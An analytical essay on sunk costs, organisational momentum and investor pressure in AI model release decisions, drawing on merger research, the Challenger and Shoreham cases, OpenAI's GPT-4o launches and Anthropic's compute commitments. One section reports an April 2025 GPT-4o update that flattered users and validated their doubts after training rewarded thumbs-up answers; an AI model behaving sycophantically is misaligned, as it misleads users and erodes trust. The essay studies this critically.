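An effect of 0.496 is moderate. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person with high sunk costs is more committed than about 69 percent of people without them. Many people who have spent nothing are therefore more eager to continue than many who have spent a lot. The difference between utilization and progress decisions could easily be due to chance, so these results give no firm reason to expect a stronger bias when a developer is releasing a model than when it is repairing one.

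Results varied widely between studies, especially for progress decisions. Some experiments found very strong effects, and a few found effects in the opposite direction. Roth and colleagues also warn that their figures are net effects that may partly reflect factors other than sunk costs, which is particularly likely for progress decisions. The 0.443 may therefore include some of the completion effect.

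Leaving out unpublished studies could also distort the average, since journals prefer positive results. Roth and colleagues calculated that 148 more studies with no effect would be needed to bring the average down to 0.2, which most researchers would call small. This is only partly reassuring, because they assumed that the missing studies average zero. If some of them found a reverse effect, fewer would be enough.

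Roth and colleagues found no significant reduction in the sunk cost effect among people with business training. In one study they review, bank employees trained in economic decisions still showed the effect when choosing between holidays. In other studies, people who knew the subject did not show it at all, or trained accountants and business students decided better than psychology students. The evidence on professionals is very limited, since only three of the samples consisted of non-students familiar with economic decisions. Roth and colleagues suspect that experiments on students exaggerate how readily managers escalate.

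### When people ignore what they have spent

Most of these experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and some well-known studies of real choices have found no sunk cost effect. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in which Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices, then measured how much of it they used. If sunk costs mattered, households that paid more should have used more, but the price had no consistent effect on use.

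Roth and colleagues reply that the households could store the solution, so leaving it in the cupboard for a week would not waste it, whereas a theatre ticket is worthless after the performance. They add that the experiment did nothing to remind people of what they had paid. Both points seem reasonable, though similar arguments could explain away many inconvenient results. If they are right, an unreleased AI model resembles the ticket more than the solution. Its commercial value falls quickly as newer models appear, and the people deciding whether to release it know roughly what it cost.

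Friedman and colleagues designed a computer game in which players sailed between islands and dug for treasure, using up part of a limited budget on each voyage. Most players ignored the cost of reaching an island when deciding whether to leave, and did not dig for too long on the expensive ones. Negrini and colleagues found a reverse sunk-cost effect when people invested real money, but the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios.

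These results weaken the case for a universal bias. People who say they would finish the doomed aircraft may be giving the answer that sounds sensible in a story, and may behave differently when their own money is at stake. But studies do not consistently find this difference between real and imaginary choices. Among progress decisions, Roth and colleagues found stronger effects in the few surveys and field studies than in scenario experiments. At one all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant, customers who had paid full price ate more slices than those who had paid half.

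Games also differ from corporate decisions in ways that may favour rational play. A player learns the rules within minutes, can see the cost of every move, and never has to admit a mistake to anyone. Executives with a doubtful model have none of these advantages, so studies of executives are better evidence of how they behave.

### Mergers that became more expensive by accident

Company records are hard to interpret because firms choose what to spend. Several researchers have found that American basketball teams stay committed to players they picked early in the draft. That may be a sunk-cost effect, or the teams may have thought highly of those players from the start and been slow to change their minds. Researchers can separate these explanations when the cost rises by chance after the decision.

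Guenzel (*Journal of Finance*, 2025) found such cases in mergers. When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares. The deal takes 105 days on average to complete, and the value of the shares moves with the stock market in the meantime. Suppose a company agrees to hand over two million shares worth $50 each. If a rise in the whole market lifts the share price to $54, the business costs $108 million instead of $100 million, though the buyer has learned nothing new about it and spent no more cash.

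The buyer's share price may also move because investors change their minds about the merger. Guenzel therefore used only the part of the change that came from the market as a whole, adjusted for how strongly the buyer's industry usually follows the market. He also subtracted the average rise expected over the period, because otherwise slower deals would have looked more expensive. He then compared deals from the same year with different market movements between signing and completion.

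The data covered American companies that bought other businesses between 1980 and 2016. Guenzel identified 279 purchases that were paid for with a fixed number of shares and that the buyer later sold off completely, and matched them with similar purchases that the buyer had kept. The median business had cost $99 million. Buyers held the businesses they eventually sold for an average of 4.7 years.

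In Guenzel's study, moving from a deal at the 25th percentile of these accidental cost changes to one at the 75th raised the cost by about 1.3 percent of the buyer's stock market value. That increase reduced the rate at which companies later sold the business by 8 to 9 percent, so companies that would otherwise have sold 10 of these businesses in a year would have sold about nine. By comparison, financial distress in the purchased business's industry raised the rate of sale by nearly 50 percent.

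### The placebo tests

A rising stock market might affect companies in other ways, such as by making managers optimistic or improving business conditions for years afterwards. Companies might then keep what they bought during a boom regardless of the price they paid. To test this, Guenzel used market movements that could not have changed the price as a placebo.

Guenzel also tested the same mergers using the market's movement in the three months after completion, when the price was already final. He calculated how much that movement would have changed the cost if it had happened before completion. This hypothetical change did not predict which businesses companies later sold, and the estimated effect was close to zero. The result was similar when he replaced the three months with a period as long as each deal had taken to complete.

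The other test used mergers whose contracts fixed the price in dollars and adjusted the number of shares to match. The market also moved between signing and completion in these deals, but the buyer paid the same amount. Again, the hypothetical cost change had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

The placebo tests make general optimism an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out every alternative. Guenzel acknowledges that a higher price might itself change how a company runs the business it bought, which the placebo tests cannot capture because no company in them paid a higher price. He adjusted for the buyer's debt, performance and financial constraints, and the results hardly changed. Buyers might also have cancelled weaker deals when the price went up, leaving only good businesses among the expensive ones. But buyers rarely withdrew after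 a market rise, and the estimate stayed stable when he removed the deals most likely to collapse.

### Who holds on for longest

Guenzel also compared different kinds of companies and managers. The figures below show how much a rise in cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate of sale in each group. The comparisons of chief executives include only businesses that companies eventually sold, and the comparisons by company size include only years when the chief executive who made the purchase was still in office.

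| Group | Reduction in the rate of sale |
|---|---|
| Chief executive who made the purchase still in office | 13% |
| New chief executive | 7% |
| Financially unconstrained companies | 13% |
| Financially constrained companies | 6% |
| Smallest quarter of buyers | 16.1% |
| Largest quarter of buyers | 8.2% |

The effect shrinks by 30 to 50 percent, depending on the calculation, once the chief executive who made the purchase has left. Earlier research had shown that new chief executives sell more of their predecessors' purchases, but they may do so because they think less of those businesses or because the board wants a change of strategy. Guenzel avoids this problem by testing whether an accidental increase in cost matters more to the person who was in charge when it happened, and it evidently does. This result fits self-justification better than the mixed replications of Staw's work would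 suggest.

The estimate for new chief executives is smaller and barely distinguishable from zero. It could be due to chance, or some of the reluctance could come from the board or from the figure in the accounts. Career incentives do not seem to be the main cause among the original buyers. Young chief executives have the most to gain from pleasing a biased board, but the effect was no stronger in the youngest quarter.

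Guenzel treats company size as a rough sign of the chief executive's sophistication, because larger companies tend to hire better-paid managers from more prestigious universities. If that is right, sophistication reduces the bias but does not remove it. However, the groups are small, and large companies also differ from small ones in their boards, advisers and procedures.

The delays were fairly short. Guenzel looked at companies whose purchases had become more expensive and estimated when each would have sold the acquired business if the cost had not risen. The actual sales came an average of 87 days later, with a median delay of 38 days. During the delay, the companies' shares did 3.9 percent worse than their industry. He offers this only as suggestive evidence that the delay was costly, since the poor performance may itself have persuaded them to sell.

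### What applies to a release decision

None of these studies observed an AI developer deciding whether to release a model, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. Guenzel calls it speculative to extend his findings to research and development, though he offers some hints that similar behaviour occurs elsewhere. In interviews he cites, one venture capital manager said that "the more money that goes in, we are less likely to walk away".

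His merger data are still the best guide, because they involve experienced executives and large sums. The bias should be stronger in release decisions, though, because a developer usually decides on a release within months of training the model, while the people who approved the spending are still in charge. Companies often sell a business years after buying it, when the chief executive responsible may have gone.

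The size of the effect suggests it would matter mainly in close cases. If an accidental cost increase cuts the rate of sale by less than a tenth, and an industry's financial distress raises it by half, clear evidence of trouble can easily outweigh the bias. An executive who learns that a model will probably help someone attack a power grid is unlikely to release it only because it was expensive. The expense may sway her more if evaluators disagree about whether the model could help with such an attack.

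It is also unclear how large a training bill seems to the people paying it. Guenzel measured cost changes as a share of the buyer's total value. By that standard, a developer worth $500 billion would need to overspend by about $6.4 billion to match his interquartile increase, and a single training run may cost far less than that. But managers may instead compare the bill with their research budget or with the estimate they gave the board.

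Guenzel finds that financially constrained companies show less of the sunk cost effect. A company that runs short of money may have to sell a business it would rather keep. In AI, financial constraints probably increase the effect, so his finding should not reassure anyone about a developer that urgently needs revenue from its new model.

A bigger difference is that in nearly all this research, failure means a project will lose money for the people running it. A dangerous model may be an excellent product, and a company that releases it is not escalating in the usual sense, because its commercial plan is succeeding. The research applies more directly to a model that keeps failing its safety tests after repeated attempts to fix it, because the developer is spending more on something that isn't working and the original decision looks worse over time.

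The consequences of delay also differ. A manager who keeps a bad business 87 days too long can still sell it. If a developer gives up on repairing a model 87 days too late, it has lost only time and money, provided it has not released the model in the meantime.

Inflated estimates of success seem more worrying than open stubbornness. If the people who paid for a model read an uncertain safety result more favourably than outsiders would, they may release the model without believing that they accepted a serious risk. The record of their decision would show a careful weighing of the evidence. To detect the influence of the cost, someone would have to compare their judgement with that of people who had no stake in the model.

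## How organizations come to treat a launch as settled

Organisational momentum is the tendency of schedules, roles and announcements to make proceeding the default, so that only stopping has to be justified. Even a manager who did not approve a model's training, and who is not swayed by the money already spent on it, may find it hard to stop the launch. The launch has a date and other departments have arranged their work around it, so she would have to explain to all of them why it should not go ahead.

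Momentum and the sunk-cost effect have different causes, so removing one can leave the other in place. If somebody refunded the whole training bill just before a launch, the managers would have no spending left to justify, but customers would still expect the model on the launch date. If the company instead cancelled the date and told everyone to wait for the evaluators, the momentum would disappear even though the money had still been spent. Momentum can therefore build up around a cheap project run by unbiased people. The two usually occur together, though, because more people make plans around an expensive project.

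### From a date to a burden of proof

Companies need a launch date so that engineers know when to reserve computing capacity for customers and support staff can plan their shifts. But once the date is set, partners start building the model into their own products and executives mention the date to investors. With each of these arrangements, more people will lose something if the date moves, and few of them ever see the safety results.

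As the launch date approaches, people make exceptions. A team that runs out of time for a test may run a shorter one, or a reviewer may class an incident as minor so that work can continue. Most exceptions are defensible, and each makes the next easier to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including choices like these. Someone who objects at the final meeting is in effect also objecting to dozens of things her colleagues have already approved.

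Once a launch is treated as settled, the burden of proof often falls on whoever wants to stop it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw. A company that launches only when it is 95 percent sure the model is safe will hold it back, while one that stops only when somebody shows the model is probably unsafe will release it. They decide differently even though they read the evidence the same way, and neither has to be greedier than the other.

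The effect of a rushed test also depends on who has the burden of proof. Evaluators learn very little from a short test that finds nothing, so their estimate stays near 20 percent. Cutting the testing time therefore hurts the launch team's case if the team has to prove safety, but helps the launch if objectors have to prove danger, even if nobody intended that.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket countdown as a model for keeping a launch decision open. The launch director asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch, even if the person who gives it hasn't persuaded anyone else. However, NASA also polled its managers before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal flight, and the poll did not stop the launch.

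### The night before Challenger flew

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

Before approving a flight, NASA required contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready, and managers reviewed the certificates at three successively higher levels. After a 1985 flight damaged a back-up O-ring seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at the top two levels knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring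 problem.

On 27 January, the managers called off that day's attempt because of crosswinds, then asked everyone involved about launching the next morning. Nobody raised a concern about the boosters. The managers met again at two in the afternoon, when the forecast was for temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C). They discussed the effect of ice on water drains and emergency showers and decided to continue the countdown. They asked everyone to call if a problem arose, so from then on the launch would go ahead unless somebody spoke up.

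About half an hour later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, met in Utah and agreed that the forecast was far below any temperature for which they had data. They raised this with NASA by telephone early that evening. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager on the call, heard a recommendation to delay, while Stanley Reinartz, another NASA manager, heard questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting the next level of management, but Reinartz decided not to.

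On a second call that night, Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, Thiokol's engineers later testified that NASA's propulsion experts had attacked their data, while NASA officials said the data "didn't hold together". Thiokol's staff left the line to confer, and their managers reversed the recommendation although the engineers still opposed the launch.

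Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that NASA had expected them to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. In a normal readiness review, they would have had to show that it was safe. They could not prove the danger because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold. The missing data, which would normally have been a reason to wait, instead weakened the engineers' argument.

Giving every station a veto would not have helped, because the people who objected had no station and the manager who heard their objection did not pass it on. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The momentum built up a level or two below them, among people deciding whether awkward news was worth passing on.

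### Yielding to the schedule or getting used to the damage

In the simpler account of the Challenger disaster, managers gave in to pressure to launch on time. The Online Ethics Center describes one decision-maker whom the engineers had persuaded to recommend against flying, but who reversed himself during the teleconference under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's own management.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan considers this kind of explanation too narrow. In a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan (2006) argues that managers and engineers had spent years learning to regard O-ring damage as acceptable. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. When erosion first appeared, on the second shuttle flight, engineers calculated that the seal could tolerate more and approved further flights. That decision became a precedent for the next one. She calls this process the "normalization of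 deviance," in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because each step is small and nothing terrible follows.

The warnings were also hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Others became so frequent that they seemed to be part of the machine's predicted behavior.

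A few safe landings were weak evidence that the damage was tolerable, even though each one seemed to confirm it. As an invented example, suppose engineers think the damage is equally likely to be harmless or to destroy one shuttle in 50. Six safe flights in a row would be certain in the first case and 89 percent likely in the second. After six successes, the engineers should lower their estimate of the chance that the damage is dangerous only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

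Boisjoly's testimony fits Vaughan's account. He was one of the engineers most strongly opposed to the launch, but he too had accepted the damage within limits. The chart he showed the night before the launch included his reasons for continuing to fly under normal conditions, and he objected that this cold was not normal.

NASA's behaviour on other occasions also counts against the simpler account. Its managers had called off a launch that same day because of wind, and Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. They were willing to delay a launch when they recognised a danger. In her account, the schedule caused harm earlier, by limiting how closely NASA examined possible dangers. NASA was short of money and needed flights to secure its annual funding, so it did not make time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that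 the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

Normalisation explains the six waivers better than it explains the final evening, when the engineers no longer thought the situation normal and had asked NASA to wait. It explains why NASA's managers found their warning unconvincing. Explaining why an unconvincing warning was not enough to postpone the launch also requires the reversed burden of proof and the pressure on Thiokol's managers.

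The two accounts lead to different remedies. NASA could replace individual managers if they gave in, but their successors would inherit the same precedents if the organisation had got used to the damage. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had flown with known foam problems for years, and its managers had dismissed their engineers' concerns about this strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, noticed "echoes" of Challenger.

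This recurrence after 17 years favours Vaughan's account, but the Board's agreement with her is not independent support, because she was on its staff and wrote most of the chapter that draws the comparison. Investigators also seldom study the launches at which managers overruled a similar warning and nothing went wrong, so disaster investigations can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

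On the night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers asked NASA to wait for warmer weather, which would probably have taken days. The financial argument about sunk costs suggests that a short delay should be much easier to accept than abandoning a project, but the request still failed.

### What it took to leave Shoreham

Momentum can also last for decades. In the 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier in New York State, announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham that it expected to cost about $75 million. It abandoned the plant in 1989, having spent more than $5 billion without running it commercially.

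Jerry Ross and Barry Staw used the case in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) to examine how the reasons for persisting change. In their account, a project begins because it looks like a good investment. At Shoreham, the company expected demand to grow and nuclear power to be cheap. When costs rise and the schedule slips, psychological and social reasons become more important, as managers defend a choice they made in public. Later, the project becomes part of the organisation. Departments exist to build it, the company's finances depend on it, and outsiders such as regulators and the rest of the industry have a stake in whether it survives.

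These stages overlap, and at Shoreham momentum is hard to separate from ordinary economics. A company that has borrowed billions against future electricity sales may go bankrupt if it stops building. Meanwhile, local opposition made completion steadily less attractive. Suffolk County officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, which helped keep the plant from opening for years.

The company kept trying to open the Shoreham plant after a new chief executive took over in 1984. Judging by Guenzel's merger data, new leaders seem to find it easier to give up their predecessors' purchases, but this one inherited a company whose survival seemed to depend on the plant.

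The company finally got out through a settlement with the state. It handed over the plant for one dollar, and in return the state let it recover much of the cost from its customers through higher electricity prices. Passing on much of the loss allowed the company to stop without being ruined, but it was a poor bargain for households, which paid for a plant they never used.

An AI developer that withholds one model is rarely in such a difficult position, because it usually has an earlier model to sell. Shoreham is a closer parallel to a company that has staked its finances on a series of future models.

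### GPT-4o and the launch party

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was preparing for the May launch of GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT. The launch was the first big chance to apply the company's Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy that links a model's measured capabilities or risks to the safeguards it requires.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry the new tests to meet it, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted in July 2024. The Post relied on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

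OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been long enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team member said the company was rethinking its approach.

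He also said the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks, had human evaluators ready in several cities, and had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. In April, he said, the team had also agreed a fallback plan with executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested.

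The fallback plan made a warning easier to act on, because the company would have lost a slightly better model rather than the whole launch. Managers are more likely to listen to bad news when acting on it means giving up less. But the tests, as planned, would decide which model to launch, not whether to launch one. The advisers who were supposed to check the launch had to work around its date like everyone else. The plan would also have been little use if both versions had the same flaw.

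The published results suggest that GPT-4o was well within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024, rated the model low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. It rated the model just over the line from low to medium for persuasion, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium. GPT-4o solved only 1 percent of the professional-level hacking challenges and failed all 100 trials of a task that required it to copy itself and operate independently.

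Two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, so they could confirm the company's judgement but not influence that release. Many employees had expected the model to pass the tests and had objected mainly to how the company treated them.

This case is good evidence that a company can set a launch date before it has safety results and then fit the testing around the date. It does not show that OpenAI would have shipped GPT-4o if the results had been bad, and developers did stop some launches in 2026. OpenAI's leaders may also have chosen the date more because of commercial rivalry than momentum, and the Post's account does not establish their reasons.

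### The update that felt slightly off

A year later, OpenAI released a model despite some testers' doubts. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to several post-training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them.

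The update had done well on automated tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the experts who tested it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", in the words of its post-mortem. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

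The testers were in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers, although far less was at stake that weekend. They had only an impression that nobody could measure to set against the numbers supporting the launch. There was no test for sycophancy, so the absence of bad results was no evidence that the model was free of it, but it still counted in favour of launching.

It is uncertain how clearly anyone named the problem before the launch. OpenAI's post-mortem states that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and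 set up a channel on the company's internal chat system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But on OpenAI's account nobody had clearly identified the danger, while the article indicates that the company gave more weight to usage figures than to a concern its staff had already raised.

Sunk costs are an unlikely explanation. Each update took a lot of work, but OpenAI had shipped several in the past year and could have kept the existing version without writing off a pretraining run. Momentum is only a partial explanation. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had committed to a date or that partners were waiting, and the company expected the change to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance. OpenAI may simply have misread the evidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the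 biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the favourable figures, because people who tried the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

One case also can't show how much weight a company should give to testers' unease. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they have doubts about most updates, launching this one looks more reasonable than it does in hindsight.

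OpenAI changed course quickly once the update was public. By Sunday 27 April, user complaints had provided the evidence that the testers lacked. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In the post-mortem, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the user trials look good, which would relieve testers of some of the burden of proof.

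The earlier version also had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that the company had just restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

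## Pressure from investors and long-term contracts

AI developers agree to buy computing capacity years before they have the models that will use it. This creates committed costs, which a company has promised to pay but has not yet paid. Unlike the sunk cost of a past training run, these future bills can still bankrupt the company.

### When a future bill should affect a release

If a company has committed to pay the same amount whether or not it releases a model, that cost is a reason to release the model only if the company needs the model's revenue to pay it.

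Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm owes $900 million for computing over the coming year. Its older models will earn $400 million, and a new model would earn $500 million more after running costs. If the firm has $1,000 million in the bank, it can pay the bill with or without the new model, so it should release the model only if the expected liability is below $500 million, just as if it had signed no contract. If it has only $300 million in the bank and withholds the model, it will have $700 million and be unable to pay the bill. If defaulting would cost its owners a further $2,000 million, the firm does better by releasing the model at any expected liability below $2,500 million.

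Nobody in this firm is biased, although signing the contract may have been reckless. If the firm could borrow the missing 200 at a cost of 30, its limit would fall from 2,500 to 530, which would remove most of the pressure. The effect of long-term contracts on a release therefore depends on how much cash the developer has, how easily it can borrow and whether it can get out of the contracts.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

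Estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains how Reuters and MarketWatch arrived at theirs. The newest total comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes.

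| Amount | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $517 billion | The Information | Computing agreements made in the eleven months to August 2026 |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, from a confidential draft prospectus | Expected spending over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch | Potential spending under deals with different terms |
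| $900.9 billion | Anthropic | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

Some of these contracts bind Anthropic much more tightly than others. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Its agreements with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029. But *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus recorded a smaller version of that deal, at $1.25 billion a month, which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. A contract that Anthropic can leave so quickly puts little pressure on it to release a model.

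OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so outsiders know less about its contracts.

### From a contract to a launch

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so it has to forecast demand for models it has not yet trained. Its five largest deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic evidently signed the contracts expecting sales to keep growing.

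Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time. According to NDTV Profit, most of them pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements. Growth did slow, from 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

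Investors cover the gap between AI companies' costs and their revenue. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, and the company sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including staff options, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect growth. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so later buyers expected even more. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027.

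Growth, in turn, depends on new models. Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Most of the company's revenue comes from recent models, so forecasts of its revenue depend largely on future releases.

Investor expectations can affect a launch date even if no investor demands a launch. A finance director whose forecast assumes a new model in April can see how a delay until September would change it, and she can raise the problem long before any shareholder asks.

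The evidence is good for every step except the last. Anthropic acknowledges that it depends on releases, but nothing reported from its prospectus shows an investor, lender or supplier setting the date of a particular release. The suppliers' interests are also mixed. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares and sell it computing power, so they gain when customers use Claude, its family of models. But they also sell their own models, which might gain customers if Anthropic delayed a release.

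### Whether a rich company can wait

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before it sold any shares to the public, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within the following 12 months. For now, it resembles the invented firm with plenty of money in the bank. If delaying a model by three months cost it an entire quarter's revenue, it would lose about $17 billion, or 13 percent of those holdings. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because customers could keep using older models.

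The years after that are harder to judge. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The private placement and existing cash bring the total to about $237 billion. The company projects that $451.6 billion of its commitments will come due before the end of 2030, so it must find about another $214 billion, or $50 billion a year. Sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion a year, but that money must also cover salaries and payments to sales partners. On this rough count, Anthropic might just be able to pay its bills even if sales don't grow.

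Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that the company would need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to earn back what it pays. If it only avoided default, it would badly disappoint its shareholders and might then struggle to raise more money. Borrowing would not be especially cheap either, because its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

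Withholding a new model doesn't have to leave expensive chips idle. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customers have consistently wanted more computing than the company had available. At least while that shortage lasts, Anthropic could use the chips reserved for a new model to serve more customers with its existing models.

One model is also only part of what a large developer sells, and if releases overlap, another may be ready within months. In August 2026, two months after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best existing one. A pending listing evidently does not force a company to release every strong model, but this case does not isolate the effect of investor pressure,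 because a company may keep a model internal for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running it.

Axios also reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. A company that delays one model can make up some of the lost revenue with the next, but if it stops training and releasing models for a year, it has no new model to make up the loss, and the forecasts behind its contracts and share price fail together. Investor pressure should therefore affect a decision to slow down generally much more than a decision to withhold one model. It should also affect Anthropic, which earns substantially all its revenue from AI, more than Google or Meta, which have large advertising businesses. A small developer with little cash would be in the worst position.

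### What investors fear

Investors also have reasons to want caution. Anthropic told them that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A shareholder who expects to hold the stock for ten years may prefer a three-month delay to a lawsuit that lasts that long.

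Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that withholding a model does not necessarily drive investors away. In April, when the company declared its Mythos model too risky for public release, Fortune (2026) put the company's value at about $380 billion and suggested that its stance could pay off in the long run. By May, its estimated valuation was $965 billion. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, which probably explains most of the rise, so the higher valuation is not evidence that investors rewarded caution.

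However, shareholders' fear of liability is limited because they can lose only what they invested. If a model caused $3 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $1.5 trillion, the shareholders could lose their whole investment but would not have to pay the rest. The share price gives no guidance for the worst outcomes. Thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

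Investors' caution is therefore most useful against harms that are large enough to hurt the company but small enough for it to pay for, such as a data breach traced to its model. Funds that own shares in most large companies have somewhat broader interests, because they would also lose money if a model helped criminals attack those other companies. But they would need influence over the developer, and Anthropic's shareholders have very little.

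### Who can refuse the shareholders

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot force a model's release by vote. They hold 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express, and the seven co-founders hold the other 50.1 percent through one special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

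The trust has less say over a release than its four board seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a launch, they could advise against it, or replace directors and hope that the new ones would overrule the executives in time. The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, recorded that one of the four seats was vacant in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

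Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a release.

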